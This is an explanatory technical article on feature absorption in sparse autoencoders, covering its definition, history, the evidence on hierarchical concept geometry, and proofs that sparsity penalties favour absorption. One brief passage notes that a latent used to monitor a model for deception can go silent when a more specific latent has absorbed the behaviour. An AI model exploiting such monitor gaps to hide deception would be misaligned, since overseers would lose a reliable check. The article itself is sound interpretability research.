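# Feature absorption: how specific features take over general ones in sparse autoencoders

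## Sparse autoencoders, concept hierarchies and the problem of absorption

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to break a language model's internal activity into parts a person can interpret. Suppose one of its units represents "animal" and another represents "dog". Both units should activate on text about a dog, but only the "animal" unit should activate on text about a horse. Trained SAEs often learn instead to activate only the "dog" unit on text about a dog, while the "animal" unit still activates for horses, cats and most other animals. This is called feature absorption. The SAE's output is no less accurate, because the "dog" unit now supplies both "dog" and "animal", but a person who uses the "animal" unit to detect animals will miss dogs.

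### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back in. This running total is called the residual stream. The numbers at any point in the network, such as the residual stream at a given layer, are the model's activations at that point. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing SAEs, uses activations from the residual stream halfway through two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M.

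A single neuron's activation seldom has a clear meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A possible explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. There are too many combinations for all of them to be at right angles to one another, so they interfere a little. The scheme still works as long as few concepts are present at once.

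A feature, on this view, is a concept that the model represents in its activations, and the usual assumption is that each feature corresponds to a direction. An activation a is then roughly a weighted sum

a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where each d is the direction of one feature, each f is the strength with which that feature is present, and b is a constant offset. For most features on most tokens, f is zero.

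There is decent evidence for the assumption, going back to the finding that one can do a kind of arithmetic with word vectors, but it remains unproven. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Nearly three years later, Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, still considered it unclear whether linear directions and superposition accurately describe how networks store information. In the argument about absorption, "animal" and "dog" are assumed to be directions in the model, and the question is whether an SAE will find them.

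### The autoencoder and its training

An SAE takes in an activation, recodes it as a much longer list that is mostly zeros, and rebuilds the activation from that list. Two equations describe it:

f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

The first equation, the encoder, multiplies the activation a by a matrix W_enc, adds a bias, and applies a nonlinearity σ, typically ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result f has one entry for each of the SAE's hidden units, which are called latents. A latent is active, or fires, when its entry is above zero. The second equation, the decoder, adds up the columns of W_dec, each weighted by the matching entry of f, to produce the reconstruction â. Together, the columns form the dictionary. There are usually many more latents than numbers in the activation. For example, Bricken and colleagues studied a layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries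 of 512 to 131,072 latents, which they trained on 8 billion activations. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses the same two equations.

Training adjusts the matrices and biases to make a loss small. In its basic form the loss is

L = ‖a − â‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second term penalizes heavy use of the latents, and the coefficient λ sets the weight of this penalty.

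The most natural measure of sparsity for the penalty is L0, the number of latents active on an input. But L0 changes only in whole steps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. L1, written ‖f‖₁ above, is the sum of the latents' activations and serves as a smooth substitute. As Dorrell describes, the SAE could shrink every activation and lengthen the decoder columns to compensate, which would lower the L1 penalty without making the SAE any sparser. A common remedy is to fix the length of every column at 1.

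A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents on each input. BatchTopK does the same over a whole batch, so the number can vary between inputs while averaging k. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists ReLU with an L1 penalty and TopK as the popular choices. The two work differently but create much the same pressure to use latents sparingly. An L1 penalty raises the loss with each unit of latent activation, while TopK limits the number of latents per input, so a latent saved on one part of the model's activation can improve the reconstruction of another.

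Karvonen and colleagues compared SAEs with roughly 4,000 to 65,000 latents at L0 values from 20 to 1,000, and cite earlier work that found latents were most readable at an L0 between 20 and 200. So a typical SAE represents a token with a few dozen of its many thousands of latents.

The SAE loss doesn't measure whether latents are meaningful. Nobody has a list of the features inside a language model to train an SAE against, so researchers use sparsity as a proxy for finding them. Karvonen and colleagues give an extreme example of how this can fail. An infinitely wide SAE could in theory assign one latent to every possible activation, which would give perfect reconstruction with an L0 of 1 but explain nothing about the model. Absorption is a milder failure of the same kind, and is harder to notice because most of the latents involved look sensible.

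### Latents, encoder directions and decoder directions

A feature belongs to the language model, while a latent belongs to the SAE and may match a feature fully, match it only in part, or correspond to nothing in particular. Much of the early literature, including *Towards Monosemanticity*, uses "feature" for both. This becomes a problem only when someone needs to ask whether the latent labelled "animal" fires whenever the feature "animal" is present, because that question is hard to state without separate words for the two.

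Each latent also has an encoder direction and a decoder direction. The encoder direction is the latent's row of W_enc, and the latent fires if the dot product of this direction with the activation, plus the bias, is positive. The decoder direction is the latent's column of W_dec, the vector it adds to the reconstruction when it fires. In shorthand, a latent reads along its encoder direction and writes along its decoder direction. The two directions can be close for a feature that occurs independently of all others, but they don't have to be, because a standard SAE learns W_enc and W_dec as separate matrices. Absorption relies on this freedom.

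### Parents, children and absorption

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) defines parent and child features by implication. A child feature, such as "dog", can be present only if its parent, "animal", is present too, while the parent can occur without the child. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a blog post that followed up the discovery of absorption, points out that almost any statement of the form "X is Y" yields two concepts that occur together, and that it is hard to think of a concept with no such ties. Not all of these ties are strict implications (the sky is not always blue), and the case for absorption is clearest for those that are.

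Feature absorption occurs when the parent's latent fails to fire on some of the children and those children's own latents carry the parent's direction instead. In the standard example, the parent feature is "this token starts with S" and the child is "this token is the word *short*". In SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 models, one latent fires on words beginning with S but not on "short".

*Looking for Feature Absorption Automatically* gives an idealised pair of latents that would behave this way, assuming the two feature directions are at right angles. Here S is the direction for "starts with S" and T is the direction for "is the word *short*", each of length 1.

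| Latent | Encoder direction | Encoder bias | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "starts with S" | S − T | 0 | S |
| "short" | S + T | −1 | S + T |

The activation for an ordinary word such as "sand" contains S and no T. The parent's latent scores 1 and fires. The child's latent scores 1 from the dot product but loses 1 to the bias, so it stays at zero and the output is S. The activation for "short" is S + T. The parent's latent scores 1 for S and −1 for T, so it stays off. The child's latent scores 2 − 1 = 1, fires, and writes S + T. The SAE reconstructs both words exactly with one latent each, whereas a pair that kept the two features separate would need two for "short". Absorption therefore makes the code sparser without reducing accuracy, and a short proof confirms that it lowers the loss.

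Absorption damages the parent latent's encoder and the child latent's decoder. The parent's decoder direction is exactly S, so someone who inspected only the decoder would find a perfect "starts with S" latent, but its encoder has a negative component along "short". The child's decoder contains S as well as T, so turning up the "short" latent to steer the model would also push it toward words that start with S, whatever the latent's label.

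In the comments under the summary post for *A is for Absorption*, the work that introduced the term, a reader asked Joseph Bloom, one of the discoverers of absorption, how a latent can pick out all but a handful of the words that start with S. The reader argued that "snake" surely contains the "starts with S" direction, so the latent should respond to it. Bloom did not claim to know the answer, but he offered two hypotheses that fit the table above. The first is that in a space with very many dimensions, a single linear direction can represent "starts with S, and is not *snake*, and is not *sun*". The second is that because the encoder and decoder are separate, a latent's encoder can make those exceptions while its decoder still writes a clean "starts with S" direction.

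Bloom agreed with the reader's premise. A linear probe, which is a simple linear classifier trained on activations with known labels, can easily detect that "snake" starts with S, so the information is in the model's activation and the gap is in the SAE. In Bloom's words, the work is "about how SAEs obscure how models work". Dorrell raises the same suspicion about strange SAE behaviour in general, asking whether it comes from the network or from assumptions built into the tool. For absorption, a probe provides a fairly direct way to tell, at least where labels exist to train one.

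Spelling is a good test case because anyone can label which words begin with S. Most concepts have no such labels, and researchers usually work out what a latent represents by looking at the texts on which it fires most strongly. This method does not reveal absorption. The strongest examples for the "starts with S" latent will all be words that start with S, and "short" will not be among them. *Feature Hedging* gives the example of a latent for US cities that does not fire on New York or Detroit. Someone who saw Chicago, Boston and Houston in a list of its top examples would have no reason to suspect that other cities were missing.

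Such a gap means that someone using a latent to monitor a deployed model for a behaviour such as deception can't treat an inactive latent as evidence that the behaviour is absent. The model may be deceiving in exactly the way that a more specific latent has taken over. Nobody has reliable labels for deception, so the person monitoring the model has no independent check that would reveal the gap.

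### Partial absorption

In the idealised pair, the parent's latent is completely off, but often it still fires alongside the child's, more weakly than it should. This is partial absorption, and it happens because a latent's decoder direction mixes features in fixed proportions. A hypothetical example in the comments under the summary post for *A is for Absorption* is a "snake" latent whose decoder direction is 80% snake and 20% "starts with S". If an activation is 75% snake and 25% "starts with S", the latent cannot match that mixture because it can only scale the same vector up or down. The "starts with S" latent fires faintly to make up the difference. This still incurs a smaller L1 penalty than keeping the two features fully separate.

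Partial absorption complicates measurement. A latent usually counts as active whenever its value is above zero, so a parent that fires at a tenth of its proper strength still counts as active. The first measurements of absorption missed such cases because they checked only for latents that were completely silent. Karvonen and colleagues later changed the method to catch partial absorption, after manual inspection had found cases that the original metric missed.

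### Feature splitting

Absorption is related to an older observation called feature splitting, in which one general latent in a small SAE is replaced by several more specific ones in a larger SAE. Bricken and colleagues found it with base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. Their SAE with 512 latents had a single latent for base64 text. The one with 4,096 had three, which together seemed to cover the same text. One fired mainly on letters, one mainly on digits, and the third on base64 strings that decode to ordinary ASCII text. The SAE with 16,384 latents had many more base64 latents.

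The spelling example shows how splitting differs from absorption. A "starts with L" latent may split into "starts with capital L" and "starts with lower-case l". Each new latent matches its label, and together they cover every word that begins with the letter, so a reader can combine them to recover the general concept. After absorption, the "starts with L" latent has exceptions that can't be predicted from its label, and a "lion" latent has some "starts with L" mixed into it. To recover the concept, the reader would have to find every latent like "lion" without any indication of which ones they are.

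In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) object that when a "punctuation mark" latent splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, the general concept disappears from the dictionary, although the language model may well be using it. Its direction remains only as a component of the specific latents' decoders. The objection is fair if the aim is a complete inventory of what the model represents. Splitting is the lesser problem for someone who only wants to trust the labels on the latents in the dictionary, because none of those labels is false.

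Two other distortions are feature composition and feature hedging. Bussmann and colleagues use "feature composition" for the merging of independent features, as when a single latent represents "red triangle", although neither "red" nor "triangle" implies the other. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso describe feature hedging, which occurs when an SAE has too few latents, so that a latent mixes in parts of correlated features that have no latent of their own.

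### History of the term

Bricken and colleagues reported feature splitting in October 2023 and saw it as good news. They conjectured that the model contains an idealised set of very specific features, grouped in tight clusters of similar directions, and that a small dictionary summarises each cluster. If so, the exact size of the dictionary would not matter much. Demian Till's blog post *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (February 2024) argued that the L1 penalty may lead latents to represent common combinations of features instead of the individual features. In that case, at least some of the splitting would come from the training objective and tell us little about the model.

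Reports of latents that failed to fire for no known reason were also accumulating. In August 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team described a pattern it had no name for, in which a latent often fires for one prompt but not another, even though the team's interpretation of the latent implies that it should apply equally to both.

The name came a month later, in *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), a project of the London research programme LASR Labs first posted on 22 September 2024. The team tested how well SAE latents identify the first letter of a word, using more than 200 SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind had trained on its Gemma 2 models. The latents were much less reliable than linear probes, and the team attributed part of the shortfall to absorption. A version listed at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2024, subtitled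 "Studying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Splitting and Absorption in Spelling Tasks", presented first letters as a case study. The NeurIPS 2025 version, an oral presentation, makes the broader claim that optimising for sparsity causes absorption whenever the underlying features form a hierarchy.

The term's meaning is still not entirely settled. Dorrell treats absorption as one variety of splitting, in which the parent's latent becomes a latent for "none of the other subcategories". Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, instead uses the word for cases where a parent and its children, such as "fruit" with "apple", "banana" and "pear", collapse into one shared direction and no longer have separate latents. That is close to the reverse of the "short" example, where the child keeps its own latent and the parent's latent loses coverage, so measurements of one kind of absorption cannot substitute for measurements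 of the other.

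## Evidence that language models represent concepts in hierarchies

Feature absorption depends on a hierarchy in the model's activations, which is different from a hierarchy in text. In text, "dog" implies "animal" and "short" implies "starts with S" because of meaning and spelling. A hierarchy in the activations means that the model has a direction for "animal" that is separate from its directions for particular animals, is present for all of them, and affects what the model does. The relationships in text don't establish that the model has such a direction.

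Whether a missing latent is a fault depends on how the model represents the concepts. Suppose a model represented "dog", "cat" and "horse" as three directions at right angles, with no shared "animal" component. An SAE with three matching latents and no "animal" latent would describe that model correctly. An "animal" latent that does not activate on dogs is a mistake only if the model has an "animal" direction.

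*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) cites an argument by Cao and colleagues that one latent always firing when another does is not enough by itself to establish a semantic hierarchy. By that test, a latent that fires on nearly every noun would count as a parent of both "dog" and "bridge".

### What a linear probe can show

A linear probe for an "animal" direction can succeed even when the model has no such direction. If the three directions in the imaginary model are e₁, e₂ and e₃, each of length 1, then a probe that uses their sum, w = e₁ + e₂ + e₃, scores 1 on dogs, cats and horses and 0 on tables, which is perfect accuracy.

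The probe fails on an animal that was not in its training data, such as a zebra with its own direction e₄, which scores 0. If all four animals shared a component, a probe trained on the first three could learn it and recognise the zebra too. Success on new children of the same parent is therefore much better evidence for a parent direction than success on new sentences about the children in the training data. Even then, the shared component might represent something that only correlates with being an animal, such as a tendency to appear near the word "zoo".

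A probe also can't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Testing this requires changing the activation along the probe's direction and checking whether the output changes as expected. Researchers have run such causal tests on first-letter directions.

### From a concept to a vector

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) looked for parent directions in the model's last step, which computes the probability of each possible next token. This step uses the model's final activation λ(x) for the text x so far, and a fixed output vector γ(y), called an unembedding, for each token y in the vocabulary. The dot product of λ(x) and γ(y) is the token's logit, and the token's probability is proportional to e raised to that logit.

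In this framework, a concept is a set of tokens. "Mammal" includes "dog", "cats" and "Tiger", and it is subordinate to "animal" because all its tokens also belong to "animal". The word lists therefore define the hierarchy in advance, and the experiments test whether the vectors reflect it.

A vector represents "animal" if adding it to the final activation makes animal words more probable without changing two other things. These are concepts that can vary independently of "animal", such as whether the output is in French or English, and the balance between kinds of animal, such as mammals and birds. Park and colleagues prove from this that every animal token must have the same dot product with the "animal" vector, and every other token must have a dot product of zero. If "dog" had a larger dot product than "cat", adding the vector would make "dog" more probable relative to "cat". Park and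 colleagues expect trained models to satisfy this only approximately. The shared dot product also fixes the vector's length, which makes it meaningful to subtract one concept's vector from another's.

Whether two concepts are perpendicular depends on the choice of coordinates, because stretching all the output vectors in some direction and shrinking the activations to match leaves every probability unchanged. Park and colleagues estimate suitable coordinates by whitening, which centres the output vectors and rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction. Their main theorem states that, in the right coordinates, the "animal" vector is perpendicular both to the step from "animal" to "mammal" and to the difference between "mammal" and "bird".

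A small example illustrates the theorem. Let "animal" be v = (2, 0, 0), "dog" be v + r with r = (0, 1, 0), and "cat" be v + s with s = (0, 0, 1). Suppose the output vectors of the words "dog" and "cat" equal these concept vectors, and the output vector of "table" is (0, 0, 0). Adding a vector to the final activation then changes the logits as follows.

| Vector added | "dog" | "cat" | "table" |
|---|---|---|---|
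| v ("animal") | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| r (the step from "animal" to "dog") | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| v + r ("dog") | +5 | +4 | 0 |

Adding v makes "dog" and "cat" each about 55 times as likely relative to "table" and leaves the odds of "dog" against "cat" unchanged. Adding r makes only "dog" more likely. The vectors v and r are perpendicular, but the full "dog" and "animal" vectors are far from perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.89.

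Park and colleagues note that an SAE may struggle to separate "animal", "mammal" and "bird" because their vectors point in such similar directions, but a dictionary made of "animal" and the steps from it to "mammal" and "bird" would be cleanly separated. The sparsity pressure described earlier works against such a dictionary because it favours a single "dog" latent that writes v + r. The framework assigns this same vector to "dog", so an absorbed latent's decoder direction can be a good vector for the child concept.

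*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), a study of SAE design, restates the theorem as "conditional orthogonality", meaning that directions at different levels of a hierarchy are perpendicular, while directions at the same level may overlap. In the example, v and r are perpendicular but v and v + r are not, so the property holds only if each child's direction excludes its parent's.

### The WordNet tests

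To test the theory on a large scale, Park and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, with specific terms below general ones. They treated each group of synonyms as a concept and counted all the words below it as members. After dropping concepts with fewer than 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a small Google model, they had 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts. They repeated the noun tests on Meta's LLaMA-3-8B and got similar results.

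They first estimated each concept's vector from 70% of its words and projected the other 30% onto it, scaled so that a perfect member scores 1 and a non-member 0. For most concepts, the held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the output vectors among the words, the held-out words' scores dropped to about 0. This test applies the zebra test from above to hundreds of concepts and is the study's best evidence that children share a parent component. It may be somewhat too easy, however, because the word lists include plurals and capitalised forms, and the split as described could put "dog" in one group and "Dogs" in the other.

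They then tested the effect of adding a parent-level step to the final activation. The step from "plant" to "animal" raised the log-odds of an animal word over a plant word by 5.1 on average, but changed the log-odds of a reptile word over a mammal word by only −0.06. The step from "fluid" to "solid" raised the log-odds of a solid word over a fluid word by 9.8, and changed those of a "crystal" word over a "food" word by 0.38. Individual word pairs moved more than these averages suggest, as the lower-level contrasts had standard deviations between 1.1 and 1.5. The test is also weaker evidence that the model uses the hierarchy than it may seem, because logits are linear in the final activation, so the change is the same for every text and can be calculated from the output vectors alone. The test shows how an "animal" component would affect the output if the model produced one, but not when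 the model produces one.

Finally, the cosine between each parent vector and the vector from it to its child was close to zero across the hierarchy, as the theorem predicts.

### Would any group of words do?

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that these geometric results are trivial in high-dimensional spaces. They got similar plots when they ran the original code on five groups of unrelated words, one of which began "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus", "submarine", and when they used an untrained model's random output vectors. They also found that words for joy were roughly perpendicular to "sadness", although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

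Part of their explanation is that random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. In n dimensions, the cosine between two of them typically differs from zero by about 1/√n, which is 0.02 for Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions, and whitening brings the vocabulary vectors even closer to perpendicular. Near-perpendicularity alone can't account for the parent-child result. If a child and its parent were perpendicular and equally long, the step from parent to child would include a full negative copy of the parent, and its cosine with the parent would be −0.71. For the cosine to be zero, the child has to contain exactly one copy of its parent. In a similar check, Park and colleagues pair children with randomly chosen parents, and the cosine moves far from zero.

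The better explanation is that the child's words are among the words used to estimate the parent. Golechha and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up vocabulary of six perpendicular tokens, a to f, in which a, b and c are "bleggs" and a alone is a "lant". If the "blegg" vector is the average (a + b + c)/3, its dot product with a is 1/3, and so is its dot product with itself. The difference between the "lant" and "blegg" vectors is therefore perpendicular to the "blegg" vector, even though both concepts are nonsense. Golechha and colleagues actually write "blegg" as the sum a + b + c, for which the relation fails, but the estimates in the original study behave more like averages. An appendix to the published version of Park and colleagues contains essentially the same calculation, so the two groups agree on the algebra.

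That version also has a control that distinguishes between the explanations. Park and colleagues estimated every vector from its own random 70% of the words, so some of a child's words were missing from its parent's sample. If a is missing from the "blegg" sample, "blegg" and "lant" have nothing in common, but if "dog" is missing from the "animal" sample, the other animals still supply the shared component, provided there is one. The cosine stayed close to zero with the real output vectors and fell to about −0.2 with shuffled ones, roughly ten times the chance level of 0.02. The critics are correct that right angles in a plot prove little, but their argument doesn't explain this result or the projections of held-out words.

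Golechha and colleagues have the stronger argument about siblings. Park and colleagues prove that the vectors of mutually exclusive siblings form a simplex, which is a triangle for three concepts and a tetrahedron for four. The proof assumes that the model can spread its probability over the siblings in any proportions. Their evidence from real models is two plots of animal classes in Gemma-2B. But vectors form a simplex whenever none of them lies in the flat space through the others, and a few random vectors in 2,048 dimensions will almost certainly meet that condition. Golechha and colleagues also found simplices for their nonsense groups.

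### Hierarchy from word statistics alone

Even if the geometry is real, it may reveal little about how the model works. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) derive it from counts of which words appear near each other. They found that words closer together in WordNet co-occur more often, and that the strength of the association falls roughly exponentially with distance. In their tree of organisms, the fitted curve drops by about 71% with each step.

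From this, they predicted that in word2vec, an older method that builds word vectors from co-occurrence, the main directions of variation should separate broad branches first, such as animals from plants, and then finer ones, such as birds from fish. They confirmed this in word2vec vectors and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B, on trees sampled from many parts of WordNet. Both matched the prediction much better than the same vectors with shuffled labels, which is further evidence that an arbitrary group of words would not show this structure. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) reports a similar order during training, with models learning broad categories faster than narrow ones.

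When Nava and Wyart applied the parent-child test to vectors built only from the fitted curve, the steps were again nearly perpendicular to the parents. A table of word statistics has no mechanism for reasoning about animals, so this geometry can't be evidence that a language model has one. The finding matters more for how much an absorbed latent hides than for whether absorption occurs. An SAE learns from whatever structure the activations have, whatever its source, but the model may make little use of a parent direction that exists in them.

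A model could also represent a hierarchy without having a single direction for each parent concept. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that directions correspond to attributes, each with a threshold, and that a concept is the region where an activation passes a particular set of thresholds. A child concept would then meet all of its parent's conditions and some additional ones. If "animal" were such a region, it would be a mistake to look for a single "animal" latent.

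### Tests inside newer models

SAEs are mostly trained on unwhitened activations from the middle of a network, while the results of Park and colleagues are for the final layer in whitened coordinates. Their method of finding those coordinates does not work for earlier layers, and the right angles between parents and steps disappeared when they skipped the whitening. The right angle between S and T in the idealised pair of latents is therefore an assumption made for convenience, and these experiments do not show that it holds for the activations SAEs are trained on.

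Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied the middle layers of Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. Their hierarchies cover locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. Given a prompt such as "Tokyo is part of", they fitted a linear map from the activation for "Tokyo" in an earlier layer to the activation for "Japan" in a later layer. Running the map in reverse gives a direction in the earlier layer that marks things belonging to Japan. They tested on branches they had not used for fitting, such as Asia and Africa after fitting on Europe, the Americas and Oceania.

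The directions identified the correct parent 75% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B, and between 74% and 84% of the time across the four models. Accuracy fell below 2% when the researchers shuffled the parent labels. Editing activations gave direct evidence that a parent direction can affect what a model does. The researchers tried to change the model's answer, for instance by subtracting "part of France" from the activation for "Paris" and adding "part of Germany". On Llama 3.1 8B, the new parent became more probable than the old one in 56% of cases, compared with 0.14% for random changes of the same size.

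Models vary a great deal in how much they use these directions to answer. For organisms, the directions identified the parent 90% of the time in Llama 3.2 3B and 80% of the time in Qwen3 14B, but attempts to use them to change the model's answer succeeded in 65% and 12% of cases. A probe alone would have made the two models look similar. Qwen3 14B may store the information it uses in some other form, or the method may have found the wrong direction.

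Sakata and colleagues also tested whether changing a location's parent changes the levels above it. When an edit moved the Israeli city of Tiberias to Morocco, Llama 3.1 8B also favoured Northern Africa over Western Asia, and Africa over Asia. In tests on locations where all three levels should have changed, the success rates were 30% for the direct parent, 56% for the grandparent and 63% for the level above. If the model worked out each level from the one below, we would expect the success rate to be lower at higher levels. Instead, the edit seems to change several levels at once, and the researchers do not claim that the change passes through each ancestor in turn.

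All these prompts require the model to give the parent concept. Absorption concerns ordinary text, such as a sentence about walking a dog in the park, where nothing calls for the word "animal". A model might compute the parent only when a question requires it, and the "animal" direction would then be absent from many of the activations used to train an SAE.

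## Why absorption lowers the training loss: the two-feature proof

Suppose a model's activations contain the parent direction whenever a child is present, so every activation for a dog includes "animal". An SAE with one latent for each concept would then describe the model correctly. In an appendix to *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues prove that gradually moving the "animal" direction into the "dog" latent can lower this SAE's training loss without making any reconstruction worse.

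### The set-up

From here on, f stands for a feature's direction and z for a latent's activation. Let f₁ be the direction of the parent feature, "animal", and f₂ the direction of the child feature, "dog". Both directions have length 1, and they are at right angles to each other. Each feature is either absent or present at strength 1, and an activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present.

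The input is f₁ + f₂ for a dog, with probability p₁₁, and f₁ alone for any other animal, with probability p₁₀. The rest of the time neither feature is present. The probability of f₂ alone, p₀₁, is 0 because every dog is an animal. The proof assumes that every other feature is at right angles to these two and already has a perfect latent of its own, so we can ignore the rest of the SAE.

A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption, and the weights of the two latents depend on it as follows.

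| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| "animal" | f₁ − δf₂ | f₁ |
| "dog" | f₂ | f₂ + δf₁ |

The autoencoder has no biases. At δ = 0, each latent reads and writes exactly its own feature. At δ = 1, the "animal" latent has the same form as the idealised "starts with S" latent described earlier, and the "dog" latent writes both directions.

### The proof step by step

A latent's activation is the dot product of its encoder direction with the input, or zero if the product is negative. For an animal other than a dog, the input is f₁. Because f₁ and f₂ are perpendicular, the "animal" latent's activation is (f₁ − δf₂)·f₁ = 1 and the "dog" latent's is f₂·f₁ = 0. The output is f₁, which matches the input.

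For a dog, the input is f₁ + f₂. The "animal" latent now computes (f₁ − δf₂)·(f₁ + f₂) = 1 − δ, and the "dog" latent computes 1. The output is

(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

which is again correct. The "dog" latent adds exactly as much of f₁ as the "animal" latent has stopped supplying. When neither feature is present, both latents are at zero and so is the output.

The reconstruction error is therefore zero for every δ, and only the sparsity penalty can tell the solutions apart. The two activations add up to 2 − δ on a dog and to 1 on any other animal, so the expected L1 cost is

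p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

The expected sparsity penalty falls at a constant rate of p₁₁ as δ rises. If 5% of inputs are dogs and 20% are other animals, the penalty is 0.05 × 2 + 0.20 = 0.30 without absorption and 0.05 × 1 + 0.20 = 0.25 with full absorption. The penalty's weight λ scales this reduction in the loss but can't change its sign.

The frequency of other animals, p₁₀, does not affect the saving. Absorption lowers the loss even when dogs are rare, because each dog that occurs still saves λδ.

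The same algebra works for several children, provided that each has its own latent and no two occur together. The "animal" encoder then subtracts some of each child's direction, and each child's decoder adds the same amount of f₁. A child without its own latent has no decoder to add the parent's direction, so the "animal" latent must keep firing for it. This would explain why the exceptions to a general latent look arbitrary, because they depend on which children happened to get latents. If two fully absorbed children occurred together, both decoders would add f₁, and the output would contain it twice.

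### Decoder columns of unit length

Some of the saving in this calculation might come from a longer decoder column rather than from absorption. The "dog" latent's column, f₂ + δf₁, has length √(1 + δ²), which grows from 1 to about 1.41 as δ rises from 0 to 1. A longer column produces a larger output for the same activation, which is why many SAEs fix every column's length at 1.

To check, divide the "dog" column by its length and multiply the latent's activation by the same amount. The output doesn't change, but the L1 cost on a dog becomes

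(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

At full absorption this is √2 (about 1.41), compared with 1 in the original proof. The next table uses the same frequencies as before and gives the expected loss over all inputs, with the expected number of active latents for comparison.

| δ | L1 cost, original proof | L1 cost, unit columns | Expected L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.288 | 0.289 | 0.30 |
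| 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.281 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.263 | 0.275 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.271 | 0.25 |

The longer column accounted for about 40% of the original saving, but the rest is real. The sparsity penalty on a dog still falls as δ increases, because its slope, −1 + δ/√(1 + δ²), is negative for every δ. The penalty falls fastest when δ is small.

When all columns have length 1, the L1 cost of a reconstruction is the length of a path from the origin to the activation, with one straight segment for each active latent. With separate "animal" and "dog" latents, the path runs one unit along f₁ and then one unit along f₂, following two sides of a square. With the fully absorbed "dog" latent, the path runs along the diagonal, which is shorter, so the L1 cost is lower. At intermediate values of δ, the path follows f₁ for part of the way and then runs straight to the activation.

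Some SAEs don't fix the length of the columns and instead penalise each activation multiplied by the length of its column. Dorrell shows that this loss has the same optimal solutions as the one with unit columns, apart from a change of scale. In the two-feature case the penalty on a dog is again (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), so the incentive is the same under both kinds of training.

### L1, L0 and TopK

In the table's L0 column, a dog counts as two active latents for any δ below 1, because the "animal" latent still fires on dogs, however faintly. The count drops to one only when δ reaches 1. An L0 penalty would therefore be lower for full absorption than for none, but the same for every δ below 1, while an L1 penalty falls with each small increase in δ. L1 training thus naturally produces partial absorption, and an SAE's average L0 could stay the same while its general latents grew steadily weaker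 on their children.

A TopK SAE that can use two latents per input reconstructs f₁ + f₂ perfectly with or without absorption. It has no sparsity penalty to lower, so absorption gains it nothing. Absorption helps when the input contains more features than the SAE can use latents. Suppose the input also contains an unrelated feature f₃, at right angles to the others, with its own latent. The three latents have activations 1 − δ, 1 and 1, and the SAE can keep only two. It drops the "animal" latent and outputs f₂ + δf₁ + f₃, with a squared error of (1 − δ)².

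Without absorption, the SAE must leave out one of the three features, which gives an error of 1. With full absorption, one latent covers both "dog" and "animal", the freed slot goes to f₃, and the error is 0. The error falls smoothly between these two cases, because whatever part of "animal" the "dog" latent carries is still reconstructed when the "animal" latent loses its slot. So although TopK limits L0, partial absorption lowers the TopK loss, while it leaves an L0 penalty unchanged. In a BatchTopK SAE, the freed slot could go to a different token in the batch.

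The strength of this incentive depends on how often slots run out. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that an SAE with too low an L0 mixes correlated features to improve its reconstructions, and that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0. Allowing many more active latents does not solve the problem, because the paper also finds that too high an L0 leads to other solutions that mix features.

### A child that sometimes appears without its parent

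Many related concepts, such as "sky" and "blue", do not form a strict hierarchy. Let p₀₁ now be the probability that the child appears alone. The following calculation finds which weights in the same family have the lowest loss. It does not predict what a trained SAE will do.

When the input is f₂ alone, the child's latent fires at 1 and writes f₂ + δf₁. The δf₁ is wrong, and the parent's latent can't remove it because activations are never negative. The squared error is δ². Compared with no absorption, the loss changes by

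p₀₁δ² − λp₁₁δ

where the first term is the added reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity saving. For small δ, the square is much smaller than δ itself, so a little absorption always lowers the loss if the features ever occur together. The best value is δ = λp₁₁/(2p₀₁), or 1 if that is smaller.

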